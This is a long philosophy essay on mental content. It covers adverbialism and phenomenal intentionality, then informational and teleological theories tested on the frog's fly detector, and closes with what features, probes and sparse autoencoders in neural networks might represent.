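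On Kriegel's account, a conscious state represents Bigfoot because of its phenomenal character, a property it has in itself. Everything else that represents Bigfoot, including the printed word, does so because of a relation to conscious states. Neither kind of representation requires a relation to Bigfoot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026), the view that all aboutness comes at least partly from consciousness is increasingly one of the main approaches to the subject. Not everyone who takes this approach agrees with Kriegel that conscious aboutness is non-relational.

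His argument about conscious states is short.

1. Some conscious states are about things because of their phenomenal character.
2. The phenomenal character of a state is not a relation to anything outside the person.
3. So some states are about things because of a property that is not a relation to anything outside the person.

To support the first premise, Kriegel points out that a visual experience of a box of raspberries is accurate to the extent that things are as they seem. He also adapts a thought experiment from Alex Byrne. A woman is watching pictures of red apples on a monitor. Sometimes, after three seconds, an operator replaces the red apple with a green one. At other times the operator leaves the picture alone and presses a button that rewires her visual system, so that the red apple looks to her as green ones did. She cannot tell which the operator has done, because in both cases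 the *apple* seems to change. Kriegel concludes that her experience is directed at the world by its nature.

To support the second premise, Kriegel imagines a soul alone in empty space that, by luck, has experiences exactly like yours. The soul has nothing to be related to, so the phenomenal character of its experiences cannot depend on such a relation. Yet he thinks that if the soul visualises a camel, its image is clearly of a camel.

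Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and William Lycan argue in the opposite direction. They hold that phenomenal character is a matter of what an experience represents and that representing is always a relation, so they infer that phenomenal character is relational too. They would deny that the soul could have your experiences. Kriegel concedes that there may be no way to decide between the two arguments without assuming something that one side denies.

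The soul is also a problem for Kriegel's reply to Lewis. If we can represent only what we have had causal contact with, a soul that has never been in contact with anything cannot represent a camel. Kriegel would do better to give up that requirement, since we can represent Bigfoot without anyone having had causal contact with it.

Kriegel denies that conscious thoughts with the same phenomenal character differ in content in Twin Earth cases. He suggests that when you and your Twin Earth double each think of your own mother, both thoughts contain a hidden element like the word "my", which picks out a different person for each thinker. He accepts that adverbialism is not true of a thought if its surroundings help determine what kind of thought it is.

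His examples also favour his view because they involve seeing and visualising. It is much less clear that believing that Vienna lies on the Danube has its own phenomenal character, and even less clear that this character could distinguish it from a belief about Budapest. He can say that beliefs without such a character get their aboutness from other conscious states, but then the adverbial part of the theory covers less of thought than its name suggests.

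### Woodling's objection and Banick's repair

Casey Woodling objects that Kriegel's theory is intelligible only because we already understand thinking as an act with an object, so it cannot replace that model. For example, Kriegel says that an image of Bigfoot is "Bigfoot-ward-esque", and explains this as being intrinsically directed at Bigfoot. Someone who did not already know what it is to think of Bigfoot would learn nothing from this explanation.

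In *The Indispensability and Irreducibility of Intentional Objects*, Woodling keeps the objects of thought but follows Tim Crane in denying that they are a special kind of entity. For Crane, an intentional object is what a subject takes her thought to be about. Michael Gorman had argued that we cannot understand this notion when the object does not exist, and that we can describe a thought's content by saying what would satisfy it. Woodling replies that Gorman misunderstood Crane.

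However, we can describe one thing by mentioning another without implying that the second exists. Suppose a locksmith cuts a key for a lock that nobody ever makes. The easiest way to describe the key's shape is to say which lock it would open, but the shape is intrinsic to the key. An adverbialist can say that "Bigfoot-wise" describes an intrinsic property of a thought in this indirect way. To that extent, Woodling confuses how we describe a property with what the property is. But we can also measure the key and describe its shape without mentioning a lock. Kriegel has no comparable description of a Bigfoot thought, so he asks us to believe in an intrinsic property that we can pick out only by naming the thought's object.

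Banick's advice to treat experiences as events rests on an argument about what adverbs modify. On one account, an adverb turns one predicate into another, so that "ran" becomes "ran swiftly". This account does not by itself let us infer that Socrates ran from the statement that he ran swiftly. That is right for "supposedly", since someone who supposedly ran may have stayed at home, but "swiftly" then needs a special rule. On the other account, which comes from Donald Davidson, the sentence says that there was an event which was a running, was by Socrates and was swift. The inference then needs no special rule. Banick (2017), in *Intensionality and Intentionality*, argues that adverbialists about conscious thought should adopt the second account. On that account we can write "Mary is thinking of Bigfoot" as:

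∃e(thinking(e) ∧ Agent(e, Mary) ∧ Bigfoot-wise(e))

Nothing in the formula stands for Bigfoot. Banick thinks appealing to events also helps answer Woodling. If thinking is something a person does, two thoughts can differ because they are different acts, and the difference need not come from their objects.

The repair gives adverbialism a clear logical form and explains why thinking Bigfoot-wise implies thinking, but it leaves the meaning of "Bigfoot-wise" unexplained. We know what makes a run swift, because we can measure how far the runner goes in a given time. The formula would be well formed with any adverb in the last place, so we still need to explain what makes an event of thinking Bigfoot-wise rather than dragon-wise.

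### Ordinary things, abstract contents or aspects of the mind

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) disagree with each other, so *Is Intentionality a Relation?* presents the larger dispute as a conversation. Concretus holds that when he thinks about the singer Justin Bieber, he is related to Bieber himself, because that is how thinking seems to him. Abstractus answers that it would seem the same if Bieber did not exist, so how it seems is no evidence for the relation.

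Abstractus adds two objections. The "inventory problem" is that there are not enough things in the world to be the contents of all our thoughts. The thought that Santa Claus is jolly differs from the thought that Pegasus is jolly, but neither Santa Claus nor Pegasus exists to explain the difference. This is close to Kriegel's problem. The "metaphysical problem" would remain even if everything we thought of existed. Living on the same planet as Bieber does not bring him to mind, and neither do the other ordinary relations people have to him. It is hard to see how any relation to a man somewhere else could bring him to mind.

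Abstractus prefers to treat thinking as a relation to an abstract proposition. The proposition might be that someone with certain features is a pop star, and the thought counts as being about Bieber because he has those features. The proposition exists whether or not anyone fits it, so thoughts about Santa Claus are no longer a difficulty. When Concretus objects that he wants a beer, not a proposition, Abstractus replies that what he wants is that he *have* a beer, and that a real beer would satisfy this desire. Bourget favours a relational view. *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality* (2019) gives one argument for it from how experience seems, one from language and one from truth conditions.

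A third character, Mentalicus, thinks that Abstractus still faces both problems. If nothing in the physical world has redness quite as we experience it, then Abstractus needs a property of redness that exists although nothing has it. And a proposition, which has no location, is no nearer to the mind than Bieber is. Abstractus accepts the extra properties because his explanation requires them. He answers the second point by appealing to a traditional view on which abstract properties make every concrete thing what it is, because a thing is red by instantiating redness. He adds that representing may be another way for abstract things to help constitute concrete states. Mentalicus finds it mysterious that there should be two such relations, and Abstractus has shown at most that his view is coherent.

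Mentalicus defends the view that a content is an aspect of a mental state, such as its phenomenal character. A person has the content just by being in the state, so she does not need to reach anything outside her mind. Kriegel's adverbialism is one version of this view. It implies that no two people ever have the very same content, as Husserl's objection to Twardowski would predict. Mentalicus replies that two people agree when their contents are of the same type, which seems enough for agreement.

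### How an aspect of a mind could be true of the world

It is harder to see how an aspect of a mind could be true or false. Bourget and Mendelovici separate two jobs that contents are supposed to do. The cognitive job is to be what we think, what we reason with and what guides our behaviour. The job they call "alethic" is to set the conditions that the world has to meet for our thoughts to be true or to refer to anything. Mentalicus holds that something could do the cognitive job without doing the alethic one. Concretus could then have the kind of thoughts we call thoughts about Bieber, even though there would be no fact about what it would take for them to refer to him.

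Mentalicus thinks that contents usually get their truth conditions from criteria we accept, mostly without noticing. For instance, we may accept that a visual experience is accurate if the world is just like the experience except for not being mental. Abstractus objects that people cannot set up such a criterion unless they can already refer to something. Mentalicus replies that people can refer directly to their own contents, and can use this to refer to things outside the mind.

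This reply brings back part of the veil of perception, because Mentalicus has to explain how people who begin with only their own contents could specify a world beyond those contents. "Just like this, but not mental" may be enough for shape, but it is less clear what it requires of a wall that looks red if redness as we experience it is an aspect of a mental state. An accepted criterion is also a state with a content, so something must determine its conditions too.

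Kriegel would avoid the extra step. He says that the adverbial property makes a state the thought or experience it is, while truth or accuracy connects the state with the world. The adverbial property only has to set the conditions for being accurate, and he thinks phenomenal character does this without any interpretation. His account is simpler, but it does not explain what Mentalicus was meant to explain.

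Abstractus has the best account of truth conditions. He holds that a woman who believes that grass is green is related to that proposition, and that her belief is true if the proposition obtains. Mentalicus calls the link between obtaining and being true a further fact, but it is hard to imagine the proposition obtaining while her belief is false. Relational views therefore explain truth conditions more easily, though it is easier to explain how a person could have the content at all on a non-relational view.

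Papineau agrees with Kriegel that phenomenal character is intrinsic, but thinks that experiences represent only through their connections with the world. He therefore does not have to derive truth conditions from a mental quality.

For Papineau, the soul in empty space has your experiences but seems to have no thoughts about camels, because nothing connects it with camels. Kriegel calls a similar result nearly absurd. Papineau can reply that when we picture the soul's image, we picture one like our own images, which do represent camels. This explains the intuition fairly well, but it is less convincing about shape, for the reason Mendelovici gave. Thoughts about Bigfoot are also a problem for Papineau, since nothing connects us with Bigfoot. He could say that we put these thoughts together from parts such as *large* and *hairy*, which are connected with things that exist.

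### Systems without consciousness

Kriegel's theory implies that the internal states of a system without consciousness can represent, but only by deriving their content from conscious states. Kriegel has two arguments for this.

In one, he claims that something is a representation only if it could represent something *to* someone. A conscious perception of a rabbit represents the rabbit to the perceiver, while a subliminal perception represents it, but not to her. He infers that only conscious states can represent something to someone without help from other representations. The argument depends on its opening claim, which suits maps and road signs better than brain states. The subliminal perception may affect what she does next whether or not it represents the rabbit to anyone.

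The other argument starts from Daniel Dennett's proposal that we should treat something as representing when it is useful to interpret it that way. An interpretation is itself a representation, so on this proposal it needs a further interpretation, which starts an infinite regress. Kriegel compares this to the regress that arises if every belief depends on another belief for its justification. To stop the regress, he says, some representations must interpret themselves or need no interpretation, and conscious states are the only natural candidates. The regress shows that not all content can come from interpretation, but the exceptions need not be conscious, because a state might get its content from its causes or its function.

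Suppose a neural network without consciousness contains a feature that researchers label "red". On Kriegel's view, the feature represents red only because conscious beings can usefully interpret it that way. The label is not arbitrary, since an interpretation that predicted the network's behaviour badly would not be useful. The feature might represent red even before anyone had examined it, if it only needs to be open to a useful interpretation. But in a universe where nothing was ever conscious, the same network would represent nothing. Similarly, Chisholm's cash register is about sums only because of the people who use it.

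Kriegel describes another kind of adverbialism, which does not require consciousness. On this "inferentialist" version, thinking Vienna-wise is being in a state with the right role in reasoning, and he defines that role by the state's nearby causes and effects. A network could have such states without anyone interpreting them. But if the role is defined wholly inside the system, it is hard to say why a state with that role is a thought about Vienna and not about a city just like it on Twin Earth.

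Not all the views in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue require consciousness either, although the characters identify underived aboutness with consciousness. A philosopher who takes contents to be abstract could say that causes, natural functions or a shared structure relate a network's states to propositions. One who takes contents to be aspects of internal states could say that the network has contents of its own. But if Mentalicus is right about truth, a feature could play its full role in the network without setting any condition on the world. It could then be mistaken only by standards that people apply to it.

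On Papineau's view, consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent. The feature labelled "red" and the woman's visual experience both need the right connections with the world to represent anything.

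## Explaining aboutness by information, function and use

Chisholm's behaviourist opponents could not explain how a fox can put Karl in a state that is about dogs. Since the 1970s, physicalists have tried to explain this by saying what aboutness consists in. They often begin with something simpler than belief, and their favourite example is a frog catching flies.

### The frog's fly detector

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of an aluminium bowl. They moved small objects around the inside of the bowl with a magnet held outside it. One kind of fibre responded to a small dark object entering its part of the visual field, but not to a straight edge or a change in the lighting. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in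 front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name is generous, because a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat, and will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving.

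Philosophers have simplified the case by imagining a single "fly detector" whose firing makes the frog snap. Suppose we watch such a frog on 1,000 occasions, with the following results. The numbers are invented.

| What is in front of the frog | Occasions | Detector fires |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 100 | 90 |
| A moving pellet | 20 | 18 |
| Nothing | 880 | 12 |

The detector fires 120 times, 30 of them when there is no fly. We naturally call these 30 firings mistakes, but a theory of aboutness has to explain what makes them mistakes without relying on our having named it a "fly" detector.

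### Dretske on information

In 1977 Dennis Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It resembles both equally, but only Judy played the right part in producing it. Perhaps causes also determine what a brain state is about.

Fred Dretske developed this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), using the mathematical theory of information. His basic notion is what he later called "indication", as when the rings in a stump indicate the age of the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives his revised definition. A state of type R indicates that C is the case if and only if:

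1. C is the case;
2. given that R occurs and certain background conditions hold, the probability that C is the case is 1.

It follows that nothing can indicate what is not so. If there is no fire, the smoke did not indicate one. Representation therefore cannot just be indication, because a representation can be wrong.

In the table, the probability that a fly is present, given that the detector fires, is 90/120, or 0.75. This is less than 1, so firing does not indicate a fly, even on the 90 occasions when there is one. Our only reason to count the absence of pellets as a background condition would be that we already take the firing to be about flies. The probability of "a fly or a pellet" is 108/120, or 0.9. To reach 1, we have to include whatever set the detector off on the other 12 occasions. Firing then indicates "a fly, or a pellet, or whatever else sets the detector off", and it cannot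 be wrong about that.

Relaxing the definition does not help. Suppose firing represents whatever it correlates with best, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect match. Its correlation with flies is 0.80, but its correlation with "a fly or a pellet" is 0.89. If some stray event caused the other 12 firings, and always makes the detector fire, adding it raises the correlation to 0.95. Each apparent mistake disappears when we add its cause to the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". Jerry Fodor drew attention to it in 1984.

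We also can't show that a signal means "fly" by pointing out that flies are usually present when it occurs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In his hypothetical case, clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of the eagle calls. This might suit the monkeys well, because a needless glance upwards takes little effort and missing an eagle can be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", even though it would usually be false.

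Dretske's first solution was that a state acquires its content during a period of learning. Suppose we train a young frog using only flies. Only flies set off its detector during training, so we might say that firing comes to mean "fly", and that a pellet it meets later causes an error. Fodor objected that a pellet would also have set off the detector during training if the frog had met one, so we could equally say that the frog learned to respond to flies or pellets. If we reply that the lesson was about flies, we seem to be appealing to what the trainer intended, which is the kind of fact we were trying to explain.

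Another proposal is that a state is about only what causes it under normal conditions. This may exclude causes that depend on bad light or drugs, but pellets fool healthy frogs even in good light.

### Functions of indicating

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of functions with a column of mercury, whose height depends on both temperature and air pressure. The column can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function determines which of the two it measures. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, the proposal also allows for misrepresentation.

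Dretske used some ocean bacteria to illustrate a problem with this proposal. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But we could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case there is no mistake.

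Dretske concluded that a creature can represent something only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. If a creature can always learn another sign of food, its state can't represent a fixed list of signs instead of food. The requirement seems too strong, because it implies that no innate perceptual system can misrepresent anything unless learning extends it. Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition by 1988.

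Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory. The table shows one reason to doubt Dretske's attempt. If the detector's firing never made it certain that a fly was present, then the detector never indicated flies, and evolution cannot have favoured it for doing so.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

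Fodor distrusted appeals to evolution and offered a different solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Foxes can cause Karl to think "dog", but presumably only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect on him, foxes would stop too, whereas he could learn to recognise foxes and still recognise dogs. Fodor proposed that a state means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
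3. this dependence holds at the time in question, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

The last condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating does not mean "food".

The frog's detector means "fly" only if pellets set it off because flies do, and not the reverse. But the frog cannot tell flies from pellets, so any change that stopped one from setting off the detector would also stop the other. Each effect depends on the other, so the detector does not mean "fly".

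"Small dark moving thing" is a better candidate for what the frog's state is about. If flies became large and white, they would no longer set off the detector, but other small dark moving things would. So flies set it off because small dark moving things do, and not the reverse. Fodor accepted that the frog's state is about small dark moving things, so on his view a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything.

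The theory has trouble with the other 12 firings. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode could produce almost any brain state directly. If electrical noise in the frog's nerves caused those firings, it would have done so even if small dark things had no effect on the frog, so the state does not meet Fodor's conditions for meaning "small dark moving thing" either.

Small dark things also affect the detector only by casting a small dark image on the retina. If that is the only way to trigger it, then by Fodor's conditions the firing means the image. It is unclear why one thing's power to cause a thought should depend on another's, as Fodor needs. The obvious explanation of why foxes cause Karl's thought only because dogs do is that he *mistakes* foxes for dogs, but this assumes that his thought is about dogs.

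### Millikan and Neander on what the frog represents

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain content by biological function, meaning what natural selection favoured a thing for doing. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose function is to secrete saliva because that effect explains why selection favoured them. A thing can have a function it seldom performs. Papineau points out that most sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function. Unlike correlations, functions therefore provide a standard that a thing can fail to meet.

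Millikan, who set out her theory in 1984, holds that a representation stands between a system that produces it and a system that uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces the firing and the prey-catching system uses it.

1. The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, because feeding frogs is what led selection to preserve it.
2. On the past occasions when it fed frogs, the detector fired when and where there was food.
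3. That match between firing and food helps to explain how snapping fed them.
4. So firing represents that there is frog food here now.

On this view, all 30 firings without a fly are errors, assuming that the pellets are not edible. The firing need not have matched food reliably, so long as it did so often enough for frogs to benefit. The theory also explains why the firing is not about the image on the retina, since that image does not nourish the frog.

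Critics reply that for a frog to feed successfully, there must be oxygen as well as food, the fly must not carry a disease, and no crow can be nearby. Millikan's defenders can exclude oxygen because it is present whether or not the detector fires. Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about disease or crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of matching its states to them. This answer is weaker, because if most flies are healthy, signs of food are also signs of healthy food.

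Neander, in work that led to *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks at what the visual system has the function of *responding to*. For her, a sensory state represents C, and not some nearer cause such as the light from C, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C;
2. if selection also favoured responses to the nearer cause, it did so because they were a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

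No frog's eye has ever responded to how nutritious something is, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had. Frogs' eyes responded to the combination of being small, dark and moving, so that is what the state represents. The state therefore does not misrepresent pellets, but errors are still possible, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

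| Theory | What firing represents | Firing at a pellet | Firing at nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Whatever sets the detector off | Correct | Correct |
| Fodor | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Error, if firing has a content at all |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | Correct | Error |

Neander argues that vision scientists need her verdict, because they explain how an animal recognises things by citing the visible features it picks out. Millikan asks how, on this view, a tortoise could ever think of something as food, since being nutritious is not a visible feature.

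Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu favours Neander. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation puts some of them in a pleasant state whenever they see red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to enjoy the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because of this protection. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, and she accepts this. Yet a kimu with the mutation might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Redness therefore explains where a particular kimu goes, even though the absence of snorf explains why there are kimu with this state.

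The frog's case is harder to decide. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's state has no fully determinate content, and that this indeterminacy is harmless, rather like vagueness, and need not extend to human beliefs. This seems right. A woman can see a pellet as small and dark while believing it is not food, so she has one state for how it looks and another for what she takes it to be. The imagined frog has a single state for both. If Bergman is right, there may be no fact about whether its 18 firings at pellets are errors, though its 12 firings at nothing are errors on either reading.

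### Content without the right history

Theories that rely on past selection have a strange consequence. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical copy of him, which he called "Swampman". Swampman would talk as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on these theories his states have no functions and are not about anything.

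Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide here. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, though such water is impossible. Papineau says that his theory concerns what aboutness is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman does not refute it. Others, such as Bence Nanay, define a function by what a trait would now contribute to an organism's fitness, so Swampman can have functions.

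Another objection is that theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for experiences that are always wrong in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, suggests that nothing may really be coloured, in which case our experiences of colour are like this. Millikan can accept that a state is usually false, but on her theory it must sometimes have helped by matching what it represents. If nothing was ever red, no state can have helped by matching redness. The objection will not trouble anyone who is sure that tomatoes are red, but it is odd for a theory of content to settle that question.

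### Shea on relations that a system can exploit

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines correlation and function in another way. He begins with what a system achieves and asks which facts about its inner states explain how it does so. Systems that represent typically have three features:

1. They produce some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions.
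2. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.
3. They do so by means of inner states that stand in "exploitable relations" to the world.

One exploitable relation is correlation. For the frog, the outcome is getting food. When the detector fires, the probability that a fly is present rises from 0.1 to 0.75, which helps to explain how snapping at that moment gets the frog fed. Firing also correlates with images on the retina and with pellets, but those correlations do not explain the feeding in the same way. The task therefore narrows the many correlations in the table to the one with flies, which is close to Millikan's answer.

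Another exploitable relation is structural correspondence, as when distances between points on a map correspond to distances between towns. An animal might find its way by using inner states whose relations correspond to those between places. Shea's theory does not require a separate producer and user, which makes it easier to apply to brains whose parts are heavily interconnected.

Michael Rescorla and others object that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce a robust outcome. If it also closes them when the light changes, the outcome is at least minimally robust. It is not obvious that a second trigger should bring a plant so much closer to representing something.

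### Ramsey's causal relays

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a reliable detector may not represent anything. He thought that anyone who calls an inner state a representation must show that it functions as one. In a gun, pulling the trigger moves a firing pin, which strikes the cartridge. The pin's movement correlates with the trigger pull and has the function of passing on its effect, but we do not need to say that the pin represents the trigger. Perhaps the frog's detector likewise only passes on the fly's effect to the tongue.

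Appealing to error does not answer Ramsey, because a state can malfunction without misrepresenting anything. If someone drops a gun and the firing pin strikes the cartridge, something has gone wrong, but the pin has not misrepresented the trigger. Ramsey was more willing to count inner maps and models as representations, because a system uses them in place of the things they stand for. Alex Morgan replied in 2014 that this criterion does not separate minds from simpler mechanisms either, since a plant's internal clock mirrors the cycle of day and night.

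One difference between the frog's detector and a firing pin is that many different patterns of light make the detector respond in the same way. Lettvin and colleagues found that its response hardly depends on the general lighting or on how much darker the object is than its background. These patterns all come from a small, dark, moving object, and we would miss this common source if we described each chain of causes separately. This is a reason to describe the detector's state by its distant cause, though a weaker one than we have for saying that Karl is thinking of a dog.

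### Egan's explanatory gloss

Frances Egan accepts that scientists can usefully speak of representations, but doubts that nature fixes what they represent. In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014) and *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that a computational theory of vision specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes, such as one that measures how sharply light intensity changes from point to point. The same mechanism could do the same mathematics in an ear. When scientists add that it represents the edges of objects, they are giving an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics with their original question of how the animal sees.

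On this approach, the right gloss on the frog's state depends on what is being explained. Someone explaining how frogs feed themselves may say that the state represents food, while someone explaining how their eyes work may say that it represents small dark moving things. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as fine-grained as those we assume mental representations have. The post is more hopeful, and holds that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress.

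Egan's view explains why philosophers have disagreed for so long about what a frog's states represent, even though they mostly agree on how the frog works. But people give glosses, so if all content were gloss, the regress that Kriegel found in Dennett's proposal would return. Her view is therefore safer as an account of the states that cognitive science describes than of everyone's beliefs.

Shea, who replied to Egan and other critics in 2020 and 2022, holds that content explains something, because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. On this view, a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry because its internal state misrepresents them as food. Egan could answer that the frog goes hungry because pellets are not food, which is true whether or not anything in the frog represents food. The dispute matters to people who label the features of neural networks,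 and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends theories of content to them as a source of tests.

### Whether ways of sensing could have functions

Adverbialists have some reason to welcome these theories. D'Ambrosio held that the woman's hallucination would succeed only if she perceived a red square, but did not explain what gives a state of her brain that success condition. Selection or learning might explain it. An adverbialist could say that the frog senses "prey-ly" when the detector fires, and that this way of sensing is about food because such states have helped frogs get food.

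An adverbialist need not refuse this offer on the grounds that it turns representing into a relation, because theories of function do not require the thing represented to be there. When the frog's detector fires when nothing is there, its state still has its function because of the history of states of that type, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even if there is no blood left to pump. That history relates the frog to flies its ancestors ate, but those flies are not objects of its awareness. Adverbialists can allow that ways of sensing have causes and histories, and Chisholm himself used causes to define appearing.

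An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the content of a representation from its target. If you see crumpled paper blowing down the street as a cat, the paper is the target and the content is *cat*. An adverbialist can treat the perceiver's connection with the target as an ordinary relation and the content as a way of sensing. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it is related to the pellet and senses prey-ly. D'Ambrosio explains mistaking seaweed for an octopus in much the same way.

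Thoughts about unicorns are harder to explain, because unicorns have never existed, so no state can have acquired a function by matching one. The usual answer is that we build the thought of a unicorn from thoughts of horses and horns. An adverbialist who gives this answer needs adverbs with parts, each with its own function, and must then explain how the parts combine, which is the problem Jackson raised.

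Chisholm introduced "redly", in its noncomparative use, to describe how an experience is in itself, and functions do not explain this either. If a chance copy of the woman would have experiences just like hers, it would sense redly even though none of its states had a function. So a function might explain what sensing redly is about without explaining what it is. Papineau accepts that the two are separate, but Kriegel cannot, because he thinks conscious states represent by their phenomenal character alone.

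A function also does not give an experience the apparent direction toward an object that Butchvarov found missing from adverbialism. If evolution had given us a kind of headache whose function was to make us leave rooms containing carbon monoxide, then on Millikan's theory the headache would represent the gas, and would be false if there was none. But having the headache would still not seem like being confronted with a gas.

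## What features in neural networks represent

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the same input again as often as they like. It is harder to change what a frog's fly detector does and then show the frog the same fly again. Most of their recent experiments are on transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, which later layers use.

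### Four things that researchers call features

In early work on image-classification networks, a feature was usually a single neuron, a unit whose activation the network computes. Some neurons responded to red and others to vertical edges. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to us. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such a neuron polysemantic if changing its activation also affects the network's behaviour in connection with each of those things.

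Researchers therefore began to look for features in directions. If a layer has only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4, we can draw its state as an arrow from (0, 0) to (3, 4). A direction is an arrow of length one, such as φ = (0.6, 0.8). To measure how far the state points that way, we calculate 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes a concept in a direction of this sort, so that a layer's state h is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

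h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Adding more of the direction φ₁ should then make the network behave more as if the matching concept were present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works this way, while in a weaker version only some do. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and it can have many more directions than neurons if the directions overlap slightly.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It turns each state of the original network into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list. Each number in the list has its own direction, called a dictionary element or a feature. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that make its number large. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this method yields one economical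 description of the network's states but does not show that it is the only one. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and the method gives no reason to prefer either result.

Finally, a feature may be a node in a circuit. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that helps produce some behaviour, and researchers draw it as a diagram with arrows showing which nodes affect which others. The nodes may be dictionary elements or larger components, such as attention heads, which move information from one token to another. We can know what a node contributes to a circuit and still disagree about what, if anything, it represents.

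"Feature" also sometimes means a property of the input, such as being about San Francisco. Williams and colleagues trace the confusion to a failure to distinguish vehicles from contents. Researchers who use the word for vehicles still define it in different ways. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is any subspace of the network's possible states, such as a direction, which may or may not mean anything. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation must predict the presence of some concept and affect the network's behaviour accordingly. By their definition, anyone who calls a direction "the bridge feature" makes two claims that need evidence. The looser definition is safer when we are still trying to find out what a feature represents.

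In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of representational vehicle, in several formats, much as a language contains both words and sentences.

### Whether a pattern carries information

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into three tests. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these tests as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they define representation.

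Probes bear on the test of information. Suppose that half the sentences we give a network have a singular subject and half have a plural one. Before we look at the activations, our uncertainty about a sentence is one bit, as it is for a coin toss. We train a probe to read the number of the subject off the activations, and on new sentences its average error, measured in the same units, is 0.3 bits. The activations therefore leave at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty, and so carry at least 0.7 bits of information about number. If Z is the property, h the activations and H the uncertainty, the information is:

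I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Even if a probe can almost always tell from a visual system's activations whether the system is looking at a cat, that is not enough to conclude that the activations likely represent the cat, although *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that it is. The picture's pixels contain the same information, and a powerful enough probe could learn to find the cat in them without the network. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a state can carry a great deal of information about something without representing it.

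John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in 2019, which is to also train each probe on labels assigned to words at random. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so if it does, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

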